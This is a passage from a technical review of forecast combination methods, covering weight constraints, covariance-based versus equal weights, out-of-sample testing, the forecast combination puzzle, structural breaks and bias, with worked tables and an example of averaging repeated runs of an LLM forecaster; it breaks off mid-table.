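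Requiring non-negative weights that sum to one limits the extra MSE. With two forecasters, the combiner replaces any estimated weight above 1 with 1 and any below 0 with 0. With more forecasters, a standard optimisation routine finds the non-negative weights with the lowest past MSE. In this example, the constraint reduces the expected extra MSE at 20 periods from 0.049 to about 0.034, even though it rules out the true best weights. Unrestricted weights do better after about 40 periods.

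*A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* uses an earlier result by Jagannathan and Ma to explain why requiring non-negative weights resembles shrinkage. The constrained weights equal the unrestricted weights calculated from a covariance matrix with some entries reduced. In the example, reducing the covariance from 1.045 to 1 and the second variance from 1.21 to 1.12 changes the second weight from −0.375 to 0. Because such a small change is enough to bring the weight to 0, the evidence for a negative weight may be weak.

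The same paper derives upper limits on the combined forecast's MSE under different constraints on the weights. The limit is finite when the weights are non-negative and sum to one, but there is no limit when they only have to sum to one. These limits are too loose to help choose between methods for a particular record. They depend on the size of the forecasts themselves, so measuring temperature in kelvins instead of degrees Celsius would raise them without changing any error.

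If many of the constrained weights are exactly zero and the zeros move from one forecaster to another as data arrive, the weights are still unstable, though the constraint makes this harder to see. Clemen and Winkler also tried a cruder fix, which keeps the estimated weights but limits the combined forecast to the range of the individual forecasts.

### Unrestricted covariance-based weights

With m forecasts, the covariance-based weights are the row sums of the inverse covariance matrix, divided by their total. If the covariances are stable, these weights have no bias, so with enough data they beat any method whose weights are biased. The signs of failure are easy to see: the weights change sign when one period is added, the combined forecast falls outside the range of the individual ones, or the MSE is much higher on new outcomes than on the data used for fitting.

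Some forecasters also drop the requirement that the weights sum to one. If the weights sum to 0.9 and inflation stays at 5%, the combined forecast is half a percentage point too low every time, even when the individual forecasts are exactly right. *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* shows that, for given forecasts, the combined forecast has the lowest variance when the regression weights must sum to one, a higher variance when that constraint is dropped, and the highest when a constant is also added to correct the average error.

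Forcing the weights to sum to one can still be a mistake. Qian and colleagues consider an outcome that depends equally on two unrelated variables, with each forecaster observing only one of them. The best combination adds the two forecasts, giving each a weight of 1. If each variable and the unpredictable noise have a variance of 1, this sum has an MSE of 1, while the simple average, which is the best combination with weights that sum to one, has an MSE of 1.5. The constraint is most likely to matter when the forecasters use separate information and all predict values too close to the average outcome.

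### Comparing the methods in simulations

Elliott and Liao compared several of these methods using 100 past periods. The table shows the MSEs for seven forecasters, where each forecaster's own noise and the common shock have a variance of 1. The columns differ in how many of the seven forecasters are worth averaging, and the rest are near-duplicates with an optimal weight of zero.

| Method | 2 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
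|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal weights, if known | 1.500 | 1.250 | 1.200 | 1.167 |
| Simple average | 1.715 | 1.375 | 1.261 | 1.183 |
| Inverse-MSE weights | 1.715 | 1.376 | 1.263 | 1.185 |
| Shrinkage | 1.689 | 1.360 | 1.254 | 1.181 |
| Best subset | 1.528 | 1.302 | 1.260 | 1.232 |
| Estimated optimal weights | 1.596 | 1.330 | 1.278 | 1.242 |

Shrinkage was slightly better than the simple average in every column. Its results match the formula (1 − s)²B + s²C with s at about 0.06, so it hardly moved from equal weights. In the first column, setting s to 0.69 would have reduced its MSE to about 1.57, lower than that of the estimated optimal weights.

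The best subset did well in the first two columns, where averaging all the forecasts did badly. The design favours the best subset, because the optimal combination is always the average of a subset. (Elliott and Liao describe a search that starts with groups of three, but an MSE of 1.528 is possible only if the search includes pairs.) When Elliott and Liao instead drew correlations at random and required the optimal weights to be non-negative, the simple average had an MSE of 1.427, compared with 1.464 for the best subset and 1.495 for estimated optimal weights.

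In simulations that allowed negative optimal weights, estimated optimal weights had an MSE of 1.398, compared with 1.464 to 1.469 for the simple average, shrinkage and the best subset. Anyone who rules out negative weights therefore needs a reason to think they are unnecessary or too hard to estimate. All the forecasters in these simulations were equally accurate, so inverse-MSE weights could not improve on the simple average.

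### Entering the simple average as a candidate

Qian and colleagues propose a way to avoid choosing a method in advance. They distinguish cases where the best single forecaster is hard to beat from cases where a combination can do much better. Their method first makes three combined forecasts, one each from the simple average, AFTER and an unrestricted regression. It then applies AFTER again to combine these three.

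They prove that the resulting average MSE exceeds that of the simple average, or of the regression, by at most a constant divided by T. The excess over the best individual forecaster is at most a constant times log(m)/T. The constants are unspecified, so we can infer little from these bounds about a record of 30 periods.

They also tested the method on the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, with 13 to 19 forecasters and only 20 periods to set the initial weights. The 12 comparisons covered inflation, GDP growth and unemployment in two periods, with two ways of filling in missing forecasts. The table shows the range of MSEs relative to that of the simple average.

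| Method | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse-MSE weights | 0.95 | 1.02 |
| AFTER on the individual forecasts | 0.90 | 1.15 |
| Unrestricted regression | 1.01 | 8.05 |
| AFTER on the three combined forecasts | 0.90 | 1.03 |

Including the simple average removed most of AFTER's losses and kept its largest gains. Inverse-MSE weights were almost as safe and much simpler, but their gains were smaller.

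### A procedure for choosing

The number of forecasters, the length of the record and the spread of past MSEs are enough for a reasonable first choice of method. The spread can mislead, because with 20 periods and a correlation of 0.8, one of two equally accurate forecasters can easily have an MSE 1.7 times the other's by chance. The cut-offs in these steps are rough and come from algebra that assumes unbiased forecasters with stable errors.

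1. Average any near-identical forecasts into one, and let m be the number that remain.
2. If T is below about 10, use the simple average.
3. Otherwise, calculate inverse-MSE weights. If the highest past MSE is less than about 1.5 times the lowest, the simple average will do about as well. If it is more than twice the lowest, avoid equal weights unless the record is so short that chance could explain the gap.
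4. Calculate (m − 1)/T. If it is above 10%, stop at step 3. This rules out estimating covariances for four forecasters with fewer than 30 periods, or for ten with fewer than 90.
5. If it is 10% or less, estimate the covariance-based weights and keep a share of gain/(gain + (m − 1)/T). Assume a gain of 5% unless there is evidence for more. Shrink towards 1/m, or towards the inverse-MSE weights if step 3 ruled out equal weights.
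6. Require non-negative weights unless the same forecasters get negative weights in both halves of the record.
7. Keep calculating the simple average alongside the chosen method, and go back to it if the chosen method does worse on new outcomes over a long enough period that chance is an unlikely explanation.

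## Testing the weights on outcomes not used to set them

Weights can perform very well on the outcomes used to estimate them and still do badly on later ones. Researchers therefore compare combining methods out of sample, on outcomes not used to set the weights.

### Running a fair comparison

A fair comparison uses only the information the combiner would have had at the time. The researcher sets the weights from past errors, combines the forecasts for the next period, records the error once the outcome arrives, then moves forward one period and repeats. The record of past errors can grow at each step or keep a fixed length. Some researchers set the weights once and hold them for the whole test, which is simpler but ignores later errors.

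The weights should use only information available when the combined forecast was made. If forecasts look four quarters ahead, the latest forecast with a known error is a year old, so the weights can't use errors from newer ones. Statistical offices revise economic data, so the researcher should calculate the errors from the figures available at the time. The researcher must also use earlier data, not the test results, to choose settings such as the window length or the amount of shrinkage.

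Bates and Granger's output index for gas, electricity and water shows how much it matters to test weights on outcomes not used to set them. Suppose someone combining forecasts has the errors for 1950 to 1957, then forecasts each year up to 1965, updating the covariance-based weight every year.

| Year | Weight on the linear forecast | Error, covariance-based weights | Error, simple average |
|---|---|---|---|
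| 1958 | 0.93 | −0.4 | −1.7 |
| 1959 | 0.98 | −1.4 | −3.1 |
| 1960 | 1.10 | 2.3 | −0.1 |
| 1961 | 0.93 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| 1962 | 0.76 | 5.7 | 4.4 |
| 1963 | 0.47 | 5.6 | 5.8 |
| 1964 | 0.23 | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| 1965 | 0.20 | 1.6 | 4.0 |

The linear trend, which had the better record up to 1957, keeps most of the weight through 1962. The next table compares these weights with the alternatives, including the weight someone would choose after seeing all eight outcomes.

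| Choice | Sum of squared errors, 1958–1965 |
|---|---|
| Covariance-based weight fitted to 1958–1965 | 50 |
| Exponential trend alone | 52 |
| Inverse-MSE weights, updated each year | 81 |
| Covariance-based weights, updated each year | 83 |
| Simple average | 89 |
| Linear trend alone | 243 |

Covariance-based weights reduce the simple average's squared error by 44% on the outcomes used to set them, but by only 6% on outcomes not used to set them, where inverse-MSE weights do slightly better than covariance-based ones. Estimation variance explains only part of this drop, because the linear trend also became much less accurate in the 1960s.

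### Why the fitting data favour covariance-based weights

As the output index showed, no other weights that sum to one can beat covariance-based weights on the data used to calculate them. This is true even when the covariance estimates are poor.

This built-in advantage grows with the number of forecasts and shrinks with the length of the record. For unbiased forecasters with normal errors, the expected MSE on the fitting data is V* multiplied by 1 − (m − 1)/T. The table compares this with the exact increase on the next outcome, calculated earlier. It assumes that the simple average is already optimal, so any apparent improvement over it is false.

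| Forecasts | Past periods | Change in MSE on the fitting data | Change in MSE on the next outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | −5% | +6% |
| 4 | 20 | −15% | +19% |
| 10 | 20 | −45% | +90% |
| 10 | 100 | −9% | +10% |

The worse the estimated weights will perform on new outcomes, the better they fit the outcomes used to set them. A study or software package that reports only this fit therefore gives no evidence that the weights improve on the simple average.

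### Tests of ignoring the covariances

Writers trace two recommendations to the 1969 paper, ignoring the covariances and using equal weights, and the two need different tests. Newbold and Granger (1974) tested the first in *Experience with forecasting univariate time series and the combination of forecasts* and got poor results from weights that relied on estimated correlations.

According to Clemen, the statisticians who discussed the paper on its publication mostly objected to its pragmatic approach. Several argued that if another time-series forecast could improve on one from an ARIMA model (the type used in the Box–Jenkins method), then the ARIMA model must have been misspecified. This may well be true, and it is a reason to build a better model, but it doesn't help someone who has to weight the forecasts they already have.

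In the early 1980s, Spyros Makridakis organised the M-competition, which tested many forecasting methods and two ways of combining them on 1,001 economic series. Both combinations did well against the individual methods, and the simple average, which weights each forecast equally, was the better of the two. Robert Winkler, commenting on the results, stressed that the combinations did well on most types of series.

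Winkler and Makridakis (1983) tested both recommendations in a follow-up study, which has the same title as Bates and Granger's paper. They compared five procedures for estimating weights, using techniques from Newbold and Granger. Two of the five were more accurate overall than both the individual methods and the simple average. Clemen counts the study as support for ignoring correlations, so these two procedures presumably weight each method by its own past accuracy.

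This result supports the first recommendation and counts against the second. Picking the best two of five procedures after seeing the results somewhat overstates their advantage, so it may be smaller on other data. But the result shows that the early evidence did not all favour the simple average.

### Tests of equal weights

The forecast combination puzzle got its name from Stock and Watson's (2004) *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set*. Stock and Watson used quarterly data from 1959 to 1999, with up to 73 predictors per country and a separate forecast from each predictor. On average, these forecasts were worse than a benchmark that used only past output growth, and their accuracy varied over time and between countries. Combinations of them often beat the benchmark. The most successful combinations, such as the equally weighted mean, responded least to each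 forecast's recent accuracy.

The study therefore compares equal weights with weights that adapt to past performance, and provides little evidence about covariances. Unrestricted covariance-based weights were not a realistic option with 73 forecasts, because estimating them would raise the expected MSE by 79% even with errors from all 164 quarters. Stock and Watson found their result hard to explain with combination theory for a stationary environment, where variances and covariances are constant. Smith and Wallis later proposed estimation variance as an explanation that works even in that setting.

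The European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters allows a test of both recommendations. Genre, Kenny and colleagues (2013), in *Combining expert forecasts*, used it to compare the simple average with trimmed means, weights based on past performance, least-squares estimates of the optimal weights, Bayesian shrinkage, and combinations based on principal components (a few common factors extracted from all the forecasts). Only a few of these methods beat the simple average for GDP growth and unemployment, but the evidence of improvement was stronger for inflation.

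Trying many methods also raises the chance that one will look better by luck. If 20 methods are all as accurate as the simple average, and their tests are independent, the chance that at least one looks significantly better at the 5% level is 64%. White's reality check corrects for this by estimating how large the best method's gain would be from luck alone. After applying it, Genre and colleagues cautioned against assuming that any of the improvements would persist.

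In an earlier version of the same study, *Combining the forecasts in the ECB survey of professional forecasters* (2010), Kenny, Genre and colleagues were more confident, describing the improvement for inflation as apparently significant even after a correction for trying many methods. The gain for inflation is therefore sensitive to details of the analysis. Using the same survey, Conflitti, De Mol and Giannone (2012) found in *Optimal Combination of Survey Forecasts* that optimal weights are a viable choice for GDP and inflation if they are non-negative and sum to one, and Radchenko and colleagues reported sizeable gains with limited negative weights. The survey does not show that equal weights are unbeatable, but the result depends a lot on which restrictions the combiner places on the weights.

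Simulations give estimated weights an easier test than real data do. In *Forecast combinations in a DSGE-VAR lab*, Costantini, Gunter and Kunst (2014) generated artificial economies from a macroeconomic model and compared equal weights with weights of the kind Bates and Granger proposed. The Bates–Granger weights generally performed better on the artificial data, but equal weights were best in the matching application to real data. If the records are equally long, the estimation variance should be similar in both cases, so real data must contain irregularities that the artificial economies lacked.

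### When one forecaster is far better than the rest

Most of these studies combine economic forecasts of broadly similar accuracy. Ihsine and Ihsine, in *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?* (November 2026), included a case where accuracy differed widely. They predicted how much effort completed software projects had taken, using four public data sets (Kitchenham, Desharnais, China and Maxwell). They applied the same three models to each: a regression on project size, an average of the three most similar past projects, and a random forest (an average of many decision trees). Kitchenham also included a person's estimate from the start of each project.

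For each data set they split the projects at random 100 times, using 70% to fit the models and weights and 30% to test them. To set the weights, they divided the 70% into five parts and predicted each part with models trained on the other four. They then calculated the weights from the errors on projects not used to train those models.

The table shows the average absolute error in the logarithm of effort. An error of 0.4 means an estimate was wrong by a factor of about 1.5. The best individual is the one with the lowest MSE on the data used to set the weights.

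| | Kitchenham | Desharnais | China | Maxwell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of projects | 145 | 77 | 499 | 63 |
| Average correlation between models' errors | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Best individual | 0.239 | 0.428 | 0.743 | 0.552 |
| Simple average | 0.455 | 0.403 | 0.732 | 0.504 |
| Inverse-MSE weights | 0.318 | 0.402 | 0.731 | 0.508 |
| Non-negative weights | 0.250 | 0.401 | 0.733 | 0.530 |
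| Covariance-based weights | 0.256 | 0.403 | 0.734 | 0.536 |
| Covariance-based weights with shrinkage | 0.257 | 0.399 | 0.733 | 0.523 |

In Kitchenham, the simple average had nearly twice the error of the human estimate. The human's errors correlated at only 0.31 to 0.34 with the models' errors, which would normally favour combining, but the models were too inaccurate for this to help. The human's average inverse-MSE weight was 0.61, which implies that the models' MSEs were nearly five times as high. Inverse-MSE weighting still gave 39% of the weight to three models that made almost the same errors as one another. Covariance-based weighting reduced the models' share to 11%.

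Someone combining the forecasts could have predicted this result. The spread of past MSEs was far above the factor of two at which equal weights become a poor choice, and with about 100 past projects, estimating three free weights should raise the squared error by only about 3%. Maxwell is the opposite case, with three models and only 44 projects for setting the weights. Covariance-based weights had a squared error about 8% higher than the simple average's there, not far from the 5% increase that estimation should cause when equal weights are nearly optimal.

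In the other three data sets, every combination beat the best individual on average, by 1.3% to 8.6%, but none of these gains was statistically significant. The 100 splits reuse the same projects, so they contain much less information than 100 separate tests. Ihsine and Ihsine used a correction that, for splits of this size, makes the confidence intervals 6.6 times as wide as they would be if the splits were treated as independent. After they also corrected for making 20 comparisons, only the harm from equal weights in Kitchenham remained significant.

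Random splits also let later projects help to predict earlier ones. Only Desharnais records completion dates, so Ihsine and Ihsine ran another test there, fitting on 58 projects completed by 1986 and testing on 19 from 1987 and 1988. The simple average was 5.8% better than the selected individual model under random splits, but 1.6% worse in this test. Non-negative weights were still 5.7% better, and covariance-based weights with shrinkage were 4.8% better. More than half of each of these two gains came from a few repetitions in which the selection procedure picked a poor individual model. With only 19 test projects, this is weak evidence for any ranking of the methods, but it is a reason to distrust results from random splits when the task is to forecast the future.

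### Averaging repeated runs of one AI system

A combiner has no weights to learn when the forecasts come from repeated runs of the same system. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses a large language model to search the news and estimate the probability of an event. Its answers vary between runs because the model's output is partly random and each run may find different articles.

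They scored the system on ForecastBench, a public set of forecasting questions, using the Brier score, which is the mean squared error of the probabilities when an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One run | 0.1182 |
| Mean of ten runs | 0.1140 |
| Median of ten runs | 0.1138 |
| Mean without the highest and lowest | 0.1142 |

Averaging ten runs reduced the score by 3.6%. The reduction would be 4.9% against another random choice of single runs, which scored 0.1199. The formula for equally accurate forecasters implies that the average product of two runs' errors is about 96% of one run's MSE. Averaging an unlimited number of runs would therefore lower the score to about 0.1135, and ten runs already achieve 90% of that improvement.

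The runs are interchangeable, so they all have the same expected accuracy and every pair has the same expected correlation. All the rows of the true covariance matrix therefore have equal sums, and the simple average is optimal among fixed weights. If the third run of each question has the lowest MSE over the past 50 questions, that is luck, and giving it more weight only adds noise. The result supports averaging, but it isn't evidence about whether equal weights suit forecasters who really differ.

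A combiner could still try to judge which run reasoned best on a particular question. Alur and colleagues asked a language model to choose the best of the ten forecasts, which scored 0.1191. They also asked it to read all ten and produce its own forecast, which scored 0.1168. Both methods used only what the runs had already found, and both scored worse than the simple mean. A version that could search for new information to settle disagreements between the runs scored 0.1125.

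Combining the system with a prediction market is different, because the two sources have lasting differences in accuracy. On 1,610 questions from a large market, the system scored 0.126 and the market price 0.111 (lower is better). A combination with non-negative weights, fitted for each question on all the other questions, put about a third of the weight on the system and scored 0.106. The published figures imply that a simple average would have scored only about 1% worse.

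The same method made the forecasts worse on the market questions in ForecastBench, where the system alone scored 0.075 and the weighted combination scored 0.079. The combination could not have scored worse than the system on the data used to fit the weight, because the method could have put all the weight on the system. Leaving out each question in turn showed the error added by estimating the weight.

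### How much data it takes to tell two combinations apart

Many comparisons end with a significance test, and usually the test finds no significant difference between estimated weights and the simple average. To see how much this means, suppose that a combiner somehow knows the best weight for two forecasters. As before, u is the error under that weight and d is the difference between the two forecasters' errors. If a is the gap between 1/2 and the best weight, the simple average's error is u − ad, and in each period its squared error exceeds that of the best combination by

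a²d² − 2aud

The first term is the real advantage of the better weight and averages a²D. The second term averages zero but varies a lot. For the two forecasters with standard deviations of 1 and 1.1 and a correlation of 0.8, the average advantage is 0.0245 per period and the standard deviation of the difference is 0.31, nearly 13 times as large.

If the errors are normally distributed, the number of test periods needed depends only on the gain, the percentage by which the simple average's MSE exceeds the minimum. The table uses a one-sided test at the 5% level.

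| Gain from the best weight | Test periods for a 50% chance of a significant result | Test periods for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 440 | 1,000 |
| 5% | 220 | 510 |
| 10% | 110 | 260 |
| 20% | 60 | 140 |

A test needs roughly 25 divided by the gain, in number of outcomes, to have an 80% chance of detecting that gain. Detecting a 5% gain would take more than 125 years of quarterly outcomes, and even this is optimistic because it assumes the weights don't have to be estimated. Yet with two forecasters, estimated weights begin to beat the simple average after a number of periods equal to about one divided by the gain, or 20 periods for a 5% gain. A combiner can therefore have enough data to benefit from estimated weights but far too little to detect the benefit.

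Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, argue that this low power (a low chance of detecting a real difference) produces the puzzle. Earlier explanations dealt with weighted averages judged by squared error, and theirs also covers forecasts of a whole probability distribution and other measures of accuracy.

They began with the artificial series that Smith and Wallis used, in which one model forecasts from the latest observation and the other from the one before it. They fitted the models and weights on half of each series and used the other half to test the null hypothesis that the simple average is at least as accurate as the estimated weights. When the best weight was 0.25, this hypothesis was false, but the test rejected it less than half the time at every series length below 1,000 observations.

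They trace the problem to the usual practice of fitting each model first and estimating the weights afterwards. Near the best weight, a small change in the weight has almost no effect on accuracy. The noise in the comparison then comes mainly from the parameters of the fitted models, even though the test is meant to compare the weights.

Their main theorem shows that, as the sample size T grows, the standard test reliably detects a difference between two sets of weights only if the gap between them shrinks more slowly than T to the power −1/4. If the gap shrinks faster, the chance of a significant result falls to zero, below the 5% that the test should produce when the two combinations are equally accurate. The gap has to shrink this slowly because the advantage in accuracy depends on the square of the gap, while the noise in the theorem doesn't shrink with the gap. Detecting a gap half as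 large would therefore take 16 times as much data. In the simpler calculation with known weights, the noise does shrink with the gap, so four times as much data is enough.

Frazier and colleagues also built a corrected test. It multiplies the accuracy difference by the number of test periods, instead of by the square root of that number, and uses simulation to find the threshold for significance. They tried it on a case where the best weight was slightly different from 1/2. The table shows how often each test detected the difference in MSE.

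| Test | 1,000 observations | 2,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Corrected test | 15% | 30% | 65% |
| Test of whether the weight is 1/2 | 14% | 25% | 55% |

When equal weights were optimal, the corrected test gave a false alarm 2% to 3% of the time and the standard test almost never did. Testing the weight directly, which seems simpler, gave false alarms in 17% to 55% of cases when the models were judged by the probability distributions they forecast.

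In this example, the simulation's parameters imply a best weight of about 0.42. The simple average's MSE is only 0.2% above the minimum, a difference too small to matter in practice. The example shows that the standard test is badly calibrated, but the 1,000-observation result for a best weight of 0.25 is more relevant to a practical choice. Frazier and colleagues do not recommend the corrected test for every case, because a more powerful one may exist.

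### Estimating the models and the weights together

Frazier and colleagues also propose a way to avoid the puzzle. The forecaster chooses all the models' parameters and the weights together so that the combination forecasts as well as possible, instead of first fitting each model to forecast well by itself. They prove that, with enough data, this one-step method beats both the simple average and estimated weights from the two-step method, except in special cases where the two methods lead to the same parameters.

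In the artificial series, the improvement comes from fitting the two models together. Suppose each value equals 0.4 times the last value, plus 0.4 times the value before that, plus a shock with a variance of 1. Fitted separately, each model multiplies the one past value it uses by 0.67. Averaging the two forecasts then puts a weight of 0.33 on each past value, below the correct 0.4, and the error variance is 1.032. Fitted together, each model can multiply its past value by 0.8, so the average puts 0.4 on each and the error variance falls to 1.

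Both combinations use weights of 1/2, so the one-step method's improvement came from the forecasts. In this example, many other weights would do equally well once the models adjust to them. The method amounts to building one regression with both predictors, much as Newbold and Granger's critics would have advised. This removes the puzzle for a forecaster who controls the models, but someone who combines survey responses, expert judgements or purchased forecasts can't refit them and still has to choose weights.

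The real-data example used daily S&P 500 returns and two models of how volatility changes. Frazier and colleagues fitted the models to 3,783 trading days from 1990 to 2004 and tested the forecasts on 3,772 days from 2005 to 2019. They used the average log score, which is higher when a forecast gives more probability to what happens.

| Combination | Average log score |
|---|---|
| Two steps, equal weights | 3.3481 |
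| Two steps, estimated weights | 3.3459 |
| One step | 3.3596 |

The one-step method was significantly better than both of the others, and estimated weights were not significantly better than equal weights. The paper describes these as scores for the fitting period, but they probably come from the test period. The paper's description cannot be right if the estimated weights maximised the score in the fitting period, because equal weights were among the options. The one-step forecast gave about 1.2% more probability density to a typical day's return than the forecast with equal weights.

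Fifteen years of daily data is a very long record, and the theorem applies to large samples. The one-step method fits everything at once, so it estimates more parameters together. With 40 quarterly observations, it could suffer from the same estimation variance as covariance-based weights.

### What a result of "no significant difference" means

The standard test assumes the simple average is correct unless the data show otherwise. A study that started by assuming the estimated weights were correct would often fail to reject those too. A non-significant result in a few dozen test periods is therefore compatible with equal accuracy, a worthwhile gain or a worthwhile loss. Only one of 21 differences was significant in Elliott's comparisons of seven US economic series, but this is weak evidence that the weights made no difference. Correcting for trying many methods, as in the study of the European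 survey, makes a real gain even harder to detect.

Low power can explain why differences are not significant, but not why the simple average has the lower MSE in some cases. If estimated weights were usually better and the tests were too weak to confirm it, the estimated weights would still have the lower MSE in most comparisons. Among the groups of three in the US survey, they did so in only about half, and in fewer when the records were shorter. Newbold and Granger's covariance-based weights did poorly. Estimation variance or unstable weights are still needed to explain such results.

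The estimated difference in MSE and its confidence interval are more useful to someone combining forecasts than the significance test. An interval from a 10% loss to a 15% gain leaves the choice unsettled, whatever the p-value, while one from a 1% loss to a 1% gain shows that the simple average is good enough. The best way to narrow the interval is to test on many series, because no single series is likely to be long enough. Twenty-five unrelated series with 20 test periods each provide about as much information as one series with 500, enough for a good chance of detecting a 5% gain. This is a reason to trust Winkler and Makridakis's finding for two kinds of estimated weights more than a non-significant result from one country's GDP.

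## When the variance argument does not settle the choice

Estimating weights adds about V*/T to the error variance for each free weight. This formula assumes that error variances and covariances never change, that forecasts are unbiased, and that errors are independent from one period to the next. It also covers only combinations whose weights sum to one. If one of these assumptions fails, estimation variance may no longer be the main reason to choose one method over another, and a different kind of forecast may be more accurate than both the simple average and the combination with estimated weights.

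### When the best weights change

Bates and Granger's output index for gas, electricity and water shows what can go wrong when errors are unstable. Suppose that in 1957 someone combining the forecasts sets the weights from the eight errors for 1950–57 and keeps them until 1965.

| Choice | Weight on the linear forecast | Sum of squared errors, 1958–65 |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance-based weights from 1950–57 | 0.93 | 214 |
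| Inverse-MSE weights from 1950–57 | 0.65 | 122 |
| Simple average | 0.50 | 89 |
| Exponential trend alone | 0 | 52 |

Both methods favoured the linear trend because its squared errors up to 1957 totalled 18, against 33 for the exponential trend. But for 1958–65, the best fixed weight on the linear trend was only 0.09, which gives squared errors totalling 50.

Estimation variance is far too small to explain this. With two forecasts, eight past periods and stable errors, the expected MSE should be about 17% above the minimum. Here the covariance-based weights produced more than four times the minimum. The weight was wrong by 0.84, and the two forecasts had also moved apart, so D, the variance of the difference between their errors, was about 13 times as large as before. (D here is the mean squared difference, because the errors no longer average zero.)

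The index grew steadily, by about 5.6% a year from 1949 to 1957 and 5.3% a year from 1957 to 1965. Because these percentages applied to a growing base, the annual increase rose from about 4 points to about 6. A straight line and an exponential curve look much the same over a few years, and the line happened to fit better at first. The line's average error then rose from 0.1 to 4.2.

A longer record of the same kind would have made the results worse. If the record had contained the 1950–57 errors ten times over, and the combiner had updated the covariance-based weights every year as in the earlier out-of-sample test, the sum of squared errors for 1958–65 would have been 136, compared with 83 for the eight-year record. The extra evidence would have slowed the response to the linear trend's failure, so the trend would have had a weight of 0.53 in 1965 instead of 0.20.

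Discarding old errors helps only up to a point. If the best weight drifts at random, with a standard deviation of q per period, a window of n periods adds about

V*/n + Dq²n/3

to the MSE. The first term is the cost of estimation and the second is the cost of using out-of-date errors. For the two forecasters with standard deviations of 1 and 1.1 and a correlation of 0.8, the simple average adds 0.0245. If q is above about 0.03, no window length does better than that, even with centuries of data.

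Instability therefore strengthens the case for the simple average over estimated weights. It also strengthens the case for inverse-MSE weights over covariance-based ones, because inverse-MSE weights usually stay closer to equal. Equal weights can still be a poor choice, however. In this example, the exponential trend alone had little more than half the simple average's squared error.

### Do shifts explain the puzzle better than estimation error?

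Hendry and Clements think changes of this kind account for much of the simple average's success, and suspect that "estimation probably does not explain much of the success of pooling". They emphasise deterministic shifts, which are sudden changes in the average level of a variable. A forecaster may have the best record only because no shift has yet hurt their method. Estimated weights then favour that forecaster just before the method fails, as they favoured the linear trend in 1957.

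They tested the idea with artificial data in which the outcome is the sum of two inputs and some noise. Forecaster 1 sees only the first input and forecaster 2 only the second. Because the inputs have a correlation of 0.75, each forecaster's coefficient also captures part of the missing input's effect. Forecaster 1 multiplies the first input by 1.50 and forecaster 2 multiplies the second by 2.13, although the true coefficients are both 1.

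Now suppose the second input rises by 1 when the forecasts are made. Forecaster 1 does not see the rise and predicts 1 too low. Forecaster 2 overreacts and predicts about 1.1 too high. With equal weights, these errors almost cancel. The covariance-based weights put 0.61 on forecaster 1, who had been more accurate, and leave the combined forecast 0.19 too low on average.

The table shows the MSEs when the forecasters have 20 past observations. In the last row, the second input varies more, so forecaster 2 has the better record.

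| Setting | Better single forecast | Simple average | Inverse-MSE weights | Covariance-based weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Second input rises by 1 | 1.64 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Second input rises by 2 | 4.64 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Second input rises by 3, forecaster 2 has the better record | 3.00 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

In the second and third rows, the shift turns a small advantage for estimated weights into a loss. In the last row, the forecaster with the better record also suffers less from the shift, and estimated weights do much better than the simple average. Across the 20 settings with a shift in one or both inputs, covariance-based weights beat the simple average in 12, lost in seven and tied in one. Hendry and Clements chose the settings to illustrate different cases, so these counts don't indicate how often each method would win in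 a real economy, but they show that shifts do not reliably favour the simple average.

Some shifts have almost no effect on the choice of weights. If the outcome jumps for a reason that neither forecaster's input captures, all the forecasts miss in the same direction. In one such setting, the MSEs were 0.68 for the simple average, 0.67 for covariance-based weights and 0.68 for inverse-MSE weights.

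The main reply from those who blame estimation error is that the puzzle does not require shifts, since Smith and Wallis reproduced it in artificial series with constant parameters. Hendry and Clements's simulations also gave estimation error little chance to matter. Without a shift, the two forecasters' errors have a correlation of about −0.4, and the simple average's MSE is 13% above the minimum. Estimated weights should beat the average after about eight periods, and they were slightly ahead with ten. Real forecasters' errors are usually strongly positively correlated, and the gain from better weights is often smaller. The theoretical part of Hendry and Clements's paper deliberately leaves out estimation uncertainty, so it does not show how much that uncertainty contributes.

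A later paper rejects the explanation in its title, *It is not structural breaks that earn average forecasts their fame*.

Covariance-based weights should improve steadily as the record grows if estimation error is the main problem, but not if shifts are. Elliott's work on the US Survey of Professional Forecasters offers some support for estimation error, since the simple average won less often among groups with longer shared records. The comparison by Costantini and colleagues suggests shifts instead, since weights of the Bates–Granger kind did well only on artificial data. Both problems probably contribute. Estimation error can explain a loss of a few percent with two or three forecasts and a moderate record, but not a loss as large as the one on the output index.

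Someone combining forecasts who suspects a recent shift does not need to identify it first. *Forecasting in the presence of recent structural change* (2010), a Bank of England working paper, found that monitoring for breaks brought little benefit. It favoured methods that give less weight to older data, and concluded that forecast averaging was a useful default. The nearest equivalents for combination weights to methods that discount older data are the discounted procedures of 1969 and online weighting.

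### When the forecasts are biased

A bias that the forecasters share does not change the covariance-based weight that the combiner is trying to estimate, because it cancels out of the difference between their errors, but it does make the estimate noisier. If both forecasts are too low by b on average, the expected squared error added by estimating the weight rises from V*/T to about (V* + b²)/T. In the worked example, a shared bias of 1 doubles the break-even record from about 40 periods to about 80. This strengthens the case for the simple average over estimated weights, but only if the combiner does not correct the bias.

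Biases that differ between forecasters can make combining look more useful than it is, as the opposite biases in the output index forecasts did. Hendry and Clements corrected each of those forecasts by adding the average of its errors up to that point. For example, the linear forecast for 1950 was 1.0 too low, so they raised the 1951 forecast by 1.0, which changed its error from 0.7 to −0.3.

They also tried a more thorough correction, called differencing. The linear version adds the average past increase to the latest value of the index, instead of extending a line fitted to the whole history. The exponential version applies the average past growth rate to the latest value. The table shows the sums of squared errors for 1950–65. The figures for the simple average, and for the best weights after differencing, are derived from the published data.

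| Choice | Original forecasts | Corrected for past bias | Differenced |
|---|---|---|---|
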